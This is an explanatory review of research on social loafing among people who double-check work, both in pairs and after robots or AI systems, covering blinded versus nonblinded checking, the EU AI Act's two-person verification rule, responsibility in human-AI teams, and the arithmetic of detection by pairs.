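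According to her account of inspection practice, two people also rarely work as the Berlin pairs did. German nuclear safety standards require something close to it for manual ultrasonic tests. An inspector for the plant's owner and an authorised inspector must each do the test independently, and they then discuss their results until they agree closely enough. But the two inspectors often know each other, and both are likely to know what the previous inspection found. The experts she interviewed said that in other industries, a supervisor who checks an inspection usually looks only at the report sheet.

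Cymek, too, has called for studies of skilled workers in the field, in comments about a later experiment with a robot partner quoted in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. The article also reports an expectation that motivation will fall much further on long, routine shifts where people get little monitoring or feedback. The meta-analyses of social loafing instead found smaller losses outside the laboratory, but they average over many kinds of work, and probably few of those jobs were as uneventful as watching a controller that almost never fails.

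### Sharing an AI assistant

Working with a human partner may make people more careful with automated output. In experiments reported in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote code either alone with an AI assistant or with another person and an AI. Those with a human partner submitted a smaller proportion of AI-written code. They also felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, especially when both people shared the same assistant.

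Many participants attributed this to having another person there. One described a social pressure to be more deliberate because their partner could see how they used the AI. Anyone who pasted in code without understanding it also risked having to explain it to their partner. The Berlin operators did not have this pressure, because the wall hid whether they opened a reading.

This result doesn't show that pairs catch more of an AI's mistakes. Two programmers may use less AI-written code because they enjoy solving a problem together or can ask each other for help instead. Some of the code they reject may also be correct. To measure detection, researchers would have to plant errors in the AI's suggestions and count how many each person or pair missed.

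The way software presents an AI to a pair may also affect how responsible people feel. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three interfaces, called Roundtable, Peripheral and Breakout, for discussions between two people and an AI. The person in each pair with stronger preferences reported less loafing with Roundtable than with the other two, while the person with more flexible preferences reported no significant differences. The researchers give the overall effect for people with stronger preferences as *p* = .046, but their test statistic corresponds to *p* = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

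The same people said they watched for errors more with Peripheral than with Breakout, even though Peripheral was one of the two interfaces with more reported loafing than Roundtable. So an interface that makes people feel more involved in a discussion will not necessarily make them better at checking the AI's contributions. However, these are people's own ratings, and in Berlin such ratings did not show the drop in checking.

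## Does it matter whether the second checker sees the first one's findings?

Seeing the first person's findings can greatly affect how hard the second person looks, but it seems to have less effect on what the pair finds. In laboratory experiments, people who checked second without seeing the first person's findings worked about as hard as people checking alone. Those who saw a reliable partner's findings checked much less in one experiment and only slightly less, if at all, in another. In both cases the pairs still found more than one person did.

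When people check a batch one after another, someone has to decide whether the second checker sees the first one's marks (a nonblinded check) or doesn't (a blinded check).

### What loafing theory predicts for each position

In a blinded check, the two checkers are in much the same position. Neither can judge the other's work, both do the same job, and an employer who looks only at the combined result can't tell who missed what. According to social loafing theory, both should therefore make less effort.

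Showing the first checker's marks to the second affects the two checkers differently. First checkers know that a colleague will see every mark and may notice what they missed. People loaf very little when others can evaluate their work, so first checkers should work as hard as they would alone.

A second checker who can see the first one's findings learns how good the first checker is. Suppose a batch of 80 images contains nine defects and the first inspector has marked eight. A second inspector who can't see the marks has nine defects to find, while one who can see them has a single defect left. After a few such batches, the inspector who sees the marks will have learned that searching the unmarked areas almost never adds anything.

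Passing on the first inspector's marks makes the remaining defects much rarer, so the second inspector might miss more of them because of the prevalence effect, even without loafing. The experiments so far can't separate the two causes.

A second checker who sees the first one's answers may also copy them. According to Bertović, people conform to a colleague's judgement because they want approval or because they believe the colleague probably knows better. Blinding the second checker to the first one's answers prevents copying, but the second checker still knows that somebody else is doing the same check, and that knowledge is enough to produce loafing in people who monitor a machine at the same time.

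### Quality control with two other jobs to do

Cymek and Manzey tested these predictions in *Sequential human redundancy* (2022), which reports two experiments in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did three jobs at once, including quality control, which they did alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second. According to the summary in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants in the blinded experiment did not loaf in either position, although Cymek and Manzey had expected loafing in both.

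In the nonblinded experiment, second checkers received quality ratings from a highly reliable partner. They verified far less than people working alone and detected fewer defects. First checkers did not reduce their effort. Both results matched the predictions.

The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the parallel job that only they were responsible for. The operators who shared a controller in 2016 may have skipped checks to make time for their own sums and valves, but that explanation doesn't seem to apply here.

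Pairs nevertheless checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals in both experiments. A nonblinded sequence has a protection that simultaneous monitoring lacks. If first checkers work as hard as they would alone, the pair starts with one full check, and any further defects the second person finds are a gain. The second person can then make the result worse only by removing correct marks.

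### Looking for an E in the noise

Real inspectors and screeners often have only one job at a time, so Cymek ran two more experiments, published in 2024, in which people only searched images. The images imitated mammograms, with grey noise in place of breast tissue. Participants had to mark every letter E hidden in the noise and ignore every F. The letters could be on their side or upside down.

Four blurred images appeared at a time. Moving the mouse over an image sharpened a small rectangle, so the software could record how much of each image a person had uncovered. A frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. Participants could take as long as they liked, but the instructions asked them to keep pink frames to a minimum. Each person saw 320 images, of which only 32 contained a target. There were 36 targets, nine in each block of 80 images.

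The partners were imaginary, as in the earlier Berlin experiments. People in second position sat idle for about eight minutes while their partner supposedly finished the first folder. Everyone with a partner learned that only the team's combined performance would count.

Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment. Lone inspectors uncovered 89% of the image area, first inspectors 89% and second inspectors 87%. Search times did not differ significantly either. Lone inspectors found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets per block, compared with 4.47 for first inspectors and 4.10 for second inspectors. This difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what social loafing would predict.

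When Cymek combined the marks of a first and a second inspector, the pairs found 6.38 targets per block. Two independent people who each found targets at the lone inspectors' rate would together find about 5.7. The pairs did a little better because their members individually found slightly more than people working alone, though that difference may be chance. The pairs also raised 3.00 false alarms over the whole session, against 1.60 for lone inspectors, as expected when two people can each make mistakes.

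This non-significant result is weak evidence on its own that blinded partners don't loaf, because an experiment with about 20 people in each group would detect a loss of the average size in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis only about one time in four. But average detection differed in the opposite direction from what loafing would produce, and Cymek and Manzey found no loafing in their own blinded experiment, so any loss is probably modest.

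### When the second inspector sees the marks

The second mammogram experiment, with 57 people, was nonblinded. Second inspectors saw red squares where their partner had supposedly found a target, and they could remove a square if they disagreed. The experimenters had placed the squares themselves. In the first three blocks, every E had a square and nothing else did. The last block had no squares, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

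| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image area uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in the last block (of 9) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a clearly significant difference. But they did not differ significantly from lone inspectors in time, area or targets found, so the gap is not clear evidence of loafing. About two-thirds of it came from first inspectors taking longer than lone inspectors. Cymek suggests that first inspectors tried harder because a colleague would see their marks, though the difference between first and lone inspectors narrowly missed significance (*p* = .072).

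The marks can't account for much of the time saved. Only 24 of the first 240 images had any, so skipping every marked image would have saved the second inspector at most a tenth of the time in those blocks.

Second inspectors also raised significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. Cymek thinks they had adopted a stricter criterion. They had seen a partner mark every E correctly, so they may have assumed that an unmarked patch was probably clean. But the marks could also have improved their sensitivity by teaching them what an E looks like through the noise. A stricter criterion would normally reduce hits as well, yet second inspectors found nearly as many targets as lone inspectors in the last block. This comparison is rough, because the false alarms come from all four blocks and the hits from only one.

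Second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors with a questionnaire item saying they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 out of 7). Cymek reads this as a sign that second inspectors knew they were making less effort and had perhaps treated the second inspection as a quick check. The difference fell just short of significance even on a one-sided test, so it is only weak evidence.

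### What the nonblinded experiment leaves out

The timing of Cymek's detection measure is a bigger problem, because second inspectors had nothing to find until their partner stopped marking altogether. Anyone who then came across an unmarked E or two would have had good reason to stop trusting the partner. Second inspectors did uncover slightly more of the images in the last block, while the other groups uncovered less, and Cymek attributes this to the partner's misses. In most workplaces, a reliable colleague misses an occasional defect among many correct results. A second inspector might miss such an isolated error more often than this experiment suggests.

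Cymek calculated the pair's score of 6.06 by combining the targets that real first inspectors found with those that second inspectors found. The second inspectors had never seen the real first inspectors' marks, and in the last block they saw no marks at all. The score therefore shows what two people find when neither sees the other's work in that block, after one of them has spent three blocks with an excellent partner.

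For the same reason, the experiments don't show that blinded and nonblinded pairs do equally well, although their detection rates in the last block were close, at 70% and 67%. The two rates also come from separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned to work blinded or nonblinded. The results could differ if second inspectors saw the marks of real first inspectors. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who kept finding missed targets might well search harder.

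### Reliable and unreliable predecessors

The first checker's reliability may also affect how carefully the second one works. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) tested people looking for errors in documents and varied their position in the sequence of checkers. According to Cymek, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can strengthen or blur people's sense of accountability, depending on its status, and that accountability can improve both accuracy and time spent on the task.

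This is the clearest evidence that people can loaf in a sequential check even when they have no competing jobs. It also shows that a good first check can reduce the value of the second.

In Bertović's experiments on materials testing, participants searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks, pores and other flaws. In the first experiment, people who expected a second inspection to follow did as well as people working alone. The second experiment compared two groups of second checkers, one of which had heard that the previous inspector was highly experienced.

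Praise for the first checker did not make the second checkers slacken. Bertović reports that those who heard the praise did better than the others, while Cymek's summary reports no difference in detection. The supposedly experienced colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and both groups could see this from the results. The results apparently influenced them more than the praise did. But neither group worked alone, so the comparison can't rule out that both loafed equally.

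### Why did the results differ?

Most of the evidence suggests that second checkers work less hard when their partner is reliable. They reduced their effort when the partner was a reliable document checker or chemical inspector, but not when the partner was a less reliable document checker. People who were told that their partner was experienced did not reduce their effort when they could see that the partner had missed a third of the flaws. The mammogram experiment is harder to explain, because the partner made no mistakes for 240 images and second inspectors still worked almost as hard as people working alone.

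Difficulty may explain that exception. Lone inspectors found only about 40% of the targets, so second inspectors probably knew that an E was easy to overlook and that an unmarked image might still contain one. When the task is easy, a run of correct results gives much better reason to trust a partner.

Cymek's preferred explanation is workload. Participants in the chemical plant had two other jobs, and there is some evidence that people hand more of a task to a machine when they are busy. They may do the same with a human partner. But then the second checkers in the plant should have spent the time they saved on their other work, and apparently they did not. They may have wanted relief instead. Loafing theory doesn't settle the matter, because a demanding job can also make people feel that their partner needs their help. The document checkers slackened without any competing job, so a heavy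 workload can't be necessary for the effect.

The drop was larger in the chemical plant than in the mammogram experiments, although Cymek had thought beforehand that the local marks on the mammograms might increase loafing. A red square shows the second inspector exactly where to look, so it is easy to confirm the square and glance over the rest. In the plant, an alert indicated only that a product was defective, and verifying it meant checking every parameter again. Perhaps this extra work made it more tempting to accept the partner's verdict. If so, loafing depends on how much effort a check takes, and a precise mark could encourage verification by making it easier. It would still not encourage a search of the unmarked areas.

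The results may also differ less than they appear to. In the nonblinded mammogram experiment, second inspectors took slightly less time, uncovered slightly less area and found slightly fewer targets than lone inspectors. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The robot experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* showed that time and area are also imperfect measures of attention.

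The chemical and mammogram experiments differed in workload, the kind of alert and how hard the errors were to see, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. Cymek proposes running the same task with and without parallel jobs. Varying the partner's reliability in the same experiment would be at least as useful, since the evidence that it matters is stronger so far.

### Choosing between the two arrangements

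Loafing is one reason to blind the second checker to the first one's findings. Another is that agreement between two people is more informative when neither can have copied the other. In a study of 1,119,191 women screened for breast cancer in England, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found that second readers more often recalled a woman for tests after seeing that the first reader had done so, but it found no clear effect of blinding on cancer detection.

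Blinding the second checker also has drawbacks. A blinded checker can't correct the first one's false alarms, so someone has to resolve the disagreements afterwards. First checkers also no longer know that a colleague will see their marks, and that knowledge may have made them more careful in the mammogram experiment. Cymek sees a use for nonblinded checking in training, because a newcomer who follows a fairly good but fallible inspector gets many correct examples and also learns that a second look is worthwhile.

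An organiser can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by hiding the first person's findings until the second has recorded their own, then showing each the other's. The German ultrasonic inspectors Bertović describes do roughly this. Each searches without seeing the other's findings and knows that a colleague will eventually compare the two sets. Loafing theory predicts that this should work better than either arrangement alone, but none of these experiments tested it.

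### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will soon require a double check of the output of remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

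The European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation using such a system from acting on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

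The requirement does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in service by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

It is unclear whether "separately" means that the second person must not see the first one's answer, but the word at least seems to rule out one person doing the check while another signs it off. Someone who confirms a match only because a colleague already has, has arguably not verified it separately. On that reading, blinding is the most dependable way to comply.

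But the Act doesn't mention blinding, and two people can each examine a match even if one knows what the other decided. The law's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also warns against unnecessary burdens. This suggests that lawmakers intended something less strict than two independent examiners. The non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a procedure for separate verification by two people but doesn't specify what the second may see. The Act is probably best read as requiring two real acts of verification and allowing blinding without requiring it.

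Article 12, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. An investigator could therefore find out who approved a false match. But the names would not show whether the second person had looked at the two faces or at the first person's answer. Recording when each person answered and what was on their screen at the time would help show this.

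The experiments are an imperfect guide to this kind of check because their participants searched for rare targets, while people verifying a match judge a single proposed answer. Both verifiers also see the system's proposed match, so a convincing but wrong one could mislead them both even if neither sees the other's answer. Still, hiding the first verifier's answer until the second has answered should take very little effort, and it would satisfy the Act on either reading of "separately".

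## Do people also check less when their partner is a machine?

People who check a reliable machine's work sometimes miss errors they would have found alone, but the experiments don't show whether this is social loafing. The best evidence is the experiment in which students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more defects than students who worked alone.

The students who followed the robot were in much the same position as the Berlin operators who worked with the automatic controller and no human partner. But the researchers described the operators as working alone and the students as working in a team. A missed error would therefore count as complacency in an operator and as loafing in a student, although both might have missed it for the same reason.

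### Teammate or tool?

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) treated a person and an automated aid as a team of two. They started from Mosier and Skitka's three suggested reasons why people rely too much on automation. People may use the aid's answer as a shortcut, trust the aid as they would an expert, or feel less responsible because the aid shares the job. Only the third reason is part of social loafing theory, and Dzindolet and colleagues expected all three to operate together.

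They argue that people compare the aid's reliability with their own. If the aid seems better, people feel dispensable and try less hard, as they would with a stronger human teammate. Anonymity plays no part in this explanation, because it is usually clear what the person did and what the machine did.

There is some evidence that people respond to machines socially. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Riether and colleagues in which a robot's presence produced social facilitation, as a human's did. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, pairs felt social pressure to engage with an AI agent when the interface gave it a seat at their virtual table.

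But many of the causes of loafing are absent when the partner is a machine. A machine takes no share of the bonus, and nobody feels like a "sucker" for working harder than it does. When one person checks after a machine, everyone knows who missed any error that gets through. Only one link in the Collective Effort Model is clearly weaker, because the person's catches add little to what the machine has already caught.

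The dispute is therefore partly about wording, since a loafer or a complacent operator could think, "It's nearly always right, so my check adds little." The two sides disagree about whether sharing the job matters. If the problem is loafing, people should check less when their results are pooled with the machine's, even if its reliability stays the same. If it is complacency, they should check less because the machine has been reliable, whether or not anyone calls it a teammate.

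An older result seems to conflict with the idea that people relax because a good partner makes them dispensable. Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor automation while doing two other tasks by hand. The automation was right 87.5% of the time for some people and 56.25% for others. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, both groups relied on it too much, while people whose automation switched between the two levels did not. If people relaxed because they felt dispensable, they should have been more careful with automation that was wrong almost half the time. Dzindolet and colleagues reply that reliability changes people's behaviour only if it makes them think the automation is better than they are. That could explain the result if both groups had overrated their automation.

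### An experiment that would tell them apart

Researchers could test whether a machine partner has the same effect as a human one by giving the same task to three groups. One would work alone, one after a human, and one after a machine that makes the same errors as the human. If people checked less than those working alone only after the machine, something about machines would be responsible. If they checked less after both, the cause would not depend on the kind of partner.

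Even then, it would be unclear whether loafing was the cause. People who check second see an answer that lone checkers don't, and Dzindolet and colleagues note that people may use a human's answer as a shortcut, just as they use a machine's. The experiment therefore needs another group that sees the machine's marks but is told that each person is working alone with a tool and will be scored individually. Sharing the job would be the likely cause if this group checked as carefully as people without marks, whereas seeing the marks would be the likely cause if it checked as little as people who shared the job.

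No published experiment seems to have included all these groups. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, came closest to matching the partners. They gave people equally reliable advice and described its source as an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. They ran separate experiments, each with about 270 to 280 people, on loan applications, simulated X-rays and chemical containers.

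In the loan experiment, people followed the advice equally closely whatever its supposed source. They followed it less closely after seeing one obviously wrong recommendation. The advice's record therefore seems to have mattered more than its source, as one would expect from complacency. But nobody worked without advice, and Rieger and colleagues did not measure how carefully people examined an application before accepting a recommendation, so people who followed the advice equally closely may still have differed in how much they checked it.

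People in all three experiments trusted the human expert more than either machine. Students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues expected an automated aid to make fewer errors than a human helper (about 14 in 200 pictures, compared with about 46), but that helper was just the previous participant. If people loaf more with a partner they consider competent, they may loaf more with a machine than with a fellow student, but no more than with an expert.

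People do not always rely on a machine that they expect to perform well. Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures shown for three-quarters of a second. Some saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

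In another experiment, students saw the aid's answer before deciding. They answered wrongly on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the students relied on the aid too much. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because choosing whose score to be paid for is different from judging a picture. Still, they suggest that people who see a machine's answer, as anyone checking after a machine does, may be swayed by it even if they would not choose to depend on the machine.

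### Filling gift bags with a robot

In *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), participants put cotton balls of set colours and numbers into gift bags, with either a human or a robot as their partner. Each participant did this once with their output kept separate and once with it pooled in a shared collection box. Onnasch and Panayotidis expected people to loaf with both partners, but more with the robot because they would feel less pressure to justify their performance to it.

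The number of bags and the number of mistakes did not differ between the arrangements, but people reported the least effort when they shared a box with the robot. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people do less without admitting it. Perhaps people find it easier to admit that they left work to a robot than that they let down a colleague. Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that their performance measures may have been too crude, or that people may hardly have felt part of a team.

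The task also tells us little about checking, because every bag adds to the total and nobody's work is redundant.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* used a task in which most of the second person's work was redundant. Participants first watched Panda, an industrial robot arm, hold a webcam over trays of circuit boards. A cable ran from the robot to their computer, and they could hear it working behind a partition. The inspection was staged, and the experimenters had decided in advance which defects the robot would mark.

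The 42 students then spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in the mammogram experiments, the software recorded how much of each picture a person uncovered with the mouse. The pictures came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. The 20 students working after the robot saw red squares marking every defect in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last. The 22 students working alone saw no marks and believed that the robot was inspecting other boards.

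Both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of each board on average, and both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the area uncovered or the time taken. They had expected people to search less after the robot, and to slacken more as they learned how reliable it was, but neither happened.

But the students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that the robot had missed (missing 15%), while those working after the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%).

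The robot and a student together still found more defects than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and if the students left its correct marks in place, their own finds brought the total to about 94. Students working alone found about 77, or 80%. This advantage came mainly from the robot's accuracy, which the experimenters had chosen, and it would shrink with a less accurate robot. The second check is there to catch the defects a robot misses.

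### Looking without seeing

The researchers think the students in the robot group kept up the physical routine of searching but looked at the defects without properly processing what they saw.

Other experiments make this plausible. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that some people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed an error but still missed the error. Afterwards they had no idea what the information had been. In a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

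If people can look at something without taking it in, the Berlin operators may have checked even less carefully than their clicks suggest. The researchers propose measuring mental engagement through the brain's electrical activity, which might reveal a loss of attention that mouse movements don't.

The students' own reports showed no such loss. Both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. Those who worked after the robot may not have known that their attention had slipped.

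Inattention is not the only possible explanation, however. Before the last block, students working alone had been finding defects themselves for an hour or more, while those following the robot had looked through 240 pictures without a single unmarked defect. The students working alone therefore had more practice, and the others may have missed more defects because of the prevalence effect. The researchers also reported no false alarms, so the robot group may have noticed some doubtful spots but wanted more evidence before marking them.

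The groups may have differed from the start. The researchers advertised two studies to students, a "Human–robot-collaboration study" and a "Visual-inspection study", so that people would know in advance whether they would work with a robot. Students who chose the robot study may have had more faith in robots or less interest in searching pictures.

The statistical evidence for a difference is also modest. The published *p*-value of .029 matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that people would do worse after the robot, but a two-sided test would give about .06. The robot group's scores also varied much more, so a few students who missed nearly everything may account for much of the gap.

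The main limitation is that the experiment had no group that followed a human, and no group that saw the same red squares without hearing about a team. The squares might have had the same effect if the experimenters had described them as the output of a software filter. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, second inspectors who saw a human partner's marks found about as many targets as first inspectors, who saw none. But the two experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so comparing their results can't show whether people check less carefully after a robot than after a human.

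### Less effort or different effort?

In recent experiments on other kinds of work, people with an AI partner did less of the work by hand, but this doesn't mean they were loafing. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Teams with an AI made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work to the partner.

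Human-AI teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker. The people in them sent 56% more messages, many of them instructions, apparently because they had moved from writing to directing. Ju and Aral suggest that people avoid giving a human partner more than a fair share of the work but don't hold back with an AI. This could also make people more willing to leave checking to an AI, but the experiment did not test whether people caught the AI's errors.

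In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse when the experimenters presented one member as an AI, although a human expert was secretly controlling it. The difference was not significant on easy tasks. The teams were controlling something together rather than checking output, so they may have coordinated badly instead of trying less hard.

Some researchers see reduced effort as a benefit of working with machines. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (2021), Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues asked 102 people to read test reports on five cars and judge whether a company should buy them. A chatbot could give its own assessment of each report. People who reported more loafing with the chatbot also gave it more of the responsibility for the result (a strong correlation, 0.71).

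This is weak evidence of loafing. Nobody did the task alone, and the researchers measured effort only with a questionnaire. Some of its items asked whether the chatbot had made the task quicker or easier, and a person who read every report carefully could still agree with those. The correlation may show little more than a willingness to admit relying on the chatbot among people who did.

Stieglitz and colleagues coined "smart loafing" for reducing effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. This makes sense when a machine takes over a tedious job and mistakes do little harm. It is harder to apply to checking, because a checker who wants to skip only the correct outputs has to know beforehand which outputs are correct.

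### Who feels responsible, and who gets the blame?

How hard people check and how responsible they feel are separate questions. Students who inspected circuit boards after a robot said they felt as responsible as students who worked alone, but missed more defects. Studies of blame usually ask people to judge an error that has already happened, so these studies can't show whether anyone would have looked harder for it.

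Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people blame a human more when the other team member is an AI than when it is another person. Diffusion of responsibility suggests instead that people would feel less responsible when a machine shares the blame. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans. Some imagined being on the team, while others judged an employee who was. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

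| Mistake | Person judged | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified client information (study 2) | An employee | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (study 3) | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee | 55 | 64 |
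| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

People took more of the blame when their partner was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested that they had caused the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose what it did, so the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second study. But participants rated autonomy and responsibility on similar scales, one right after the other, so the two answers may have influenced each other.

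The scale also forced a trade-off between blaming the human and blaming the software, so anyone who thought it odd to blame software had to move the slider towards the human, even if they didn't think the human had done much wrong. And people who only imagine a mistake at a bank have no job to lose, so real employees might be quicker to blame the machine.

Similarly, in all three of Rieger and colleagues' experiments, participants gave a human adviser more responsibility than an equally reliable AI or decision support system.

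People feel less responsible when a machine leaves them no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six, four, two or one of the actions available.

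In the last situation, the experimenters made the drone crash whatever people did. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so having a choice apparently mattered more than the number of options.

The group with one action felt least responsible, but it also made the best decisions in the first nine situations, before the final crash, because the AI always left the correct action available. Faas and colleagues warn that people left with a token choice could become scapegoats. A person who can only approve or reject a machine's proposal may take the blame for an error, but nothing in these studies suggests that this makes them better at catching it.

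## How much loafing cancels the benefit of a second checker?

Suppose two checkers miss errors independently, and each would find no more than 90% of errors when working alone. Loafing cancels the benefit of the second checker if it cuts each person's detection rate by about a quarter to a half. The cut needed is about a quarter if a lone checker would find 90% of errors, and closer to half if they would find few.

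Suppose a person working alone finds 70 of every 100 errors. A second person who is just as good also finds 70% of the 30 that the first one missed, which is 21, so together they find 91. In general, if each person finds a share *p* of the errors, both miss a share (1 − *p*)², and the pair finds

1 − (1 − *p*)²

This counts an error as found if either person reports it.

Now suppose that having a partner lowers each person's share from *p* to *q*. The pair then finds 1 − (1 − *q*)², and it beats one person working alone only if

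1 − (1 − *q*)² > *p*

Rearranging gives (1 − *q*)² < 1 − *p*, and taking square roots gives

*q* > 1 − √(1 − *p*)

If one checker working alone finds 70% of the errors (*p* = 0.7), each member of a pair has to miss less than √0.3, or about 55%, of them for the pair to do better. Loafing therefore cancels the benefit of the second checker when it cuts each person's detection rate from 70% to about 45%, a relative drop of about 35%.

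| Share one person finds alone | Pair without loafing | Share each member must exceed | Loss that cancels the gain | Pair after a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 23% | 44% | 51% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% | 89% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 9% | 93% |

The last column uses the loss that *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found among people who expected no individual feedback. If one person working alone finds 70% of errors, a pair that loafs this much still does clearly better. If one person finds 90%, the pair does slightly worse, because a partner can catch at most nine more errors in every hundred, while loafing makes each person miss more than 22 they would otherwise have found. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second check when a lone checker is already good, which is also when people have the most reason to trust a partner.

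A 25% loss cancels the gain from a second checker when a lone checker finds about 89% of the errors. If the lone operators in those experiments found a smaller share, and partners didn't tend to miss the same failures, pairs should still have done better, though perhaps by too little to detect.

The table assumes that both people slacken. If only the second does, as may happen when they can see a reliable partner's marks, the pair finds 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the errors, where *p* and *q* are the first and second checkers' detection rates. This can't fall below *p*. If each person would find 90% of errors alone and only the second person's rate falls by a quarter, the pair finds about 97%, compared with 89% if both rates fall by a quarter.

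Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make nuclear sites less secure, partly because guards may shirk when they have more colleagues. In his model of shirking, protection falls to zero at six guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this result depends on assuming each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and that no public data supported any particular figure.

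### The formula and the Berlin results

The same arithmetic applies to the share of trials checked. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, lone operators fully checked 78% of trials, so the break-even point for each member of a pair was about 53%, or 76 of the 144 trials. Members of pairs averaged about 85, so on these averages they did not loaf enough to cancel the benefit. The formula gives about 119 trials covered between them, close to the actual 125.

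The image-inspection experiments left far more room for a second person to help. In the blinded experiment, lone inspectors found 39.8% of the targets and teams found 70.9%. The formula gives about 64% for two people who each work at the lone inspectors' rate. (*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* prints 64.93%, but its calculation comes to 63.7%.) The team members' own rates were slightly higher, and two independent people with those rates would find 73%, so the teams did not outdo independent checkers. Each member could have dropped from finding 3.6 of the nine targets in a block to about two before the pair found no more than a lone inspector.

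### When both people miss the same errors

All of this assumes that when one person misses an error, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. That is rarely true when people check the same machine's output, because some errors look right to almost everyone.

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors. Seventy-five are ordinary, such as a total that doesn't add up, and a careful checker has a 90% chance of catching each one. The other 25 are plausible, such as an invented court case with a convincing name, and a careful checker has only a 10% chance of catching each. On average, a lone checker catches 67.5 ordinary errors and 2.5 plausible ones, or 70 in all.

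If a second checker works just as hard and never sees the first one's answers, the pair misses 1% of the ordinary errors, which is less than one, and 81% of the plausible ones, which is about 20. The pair therefore finds 79 of the 100 errors, compared with 91 under the simple formula. A pair that loafed by 25% but missed errors independently would find 77. The two pairs would look almost identical to a manager who saw only the team's results, although nobody in the first pair had loafed.

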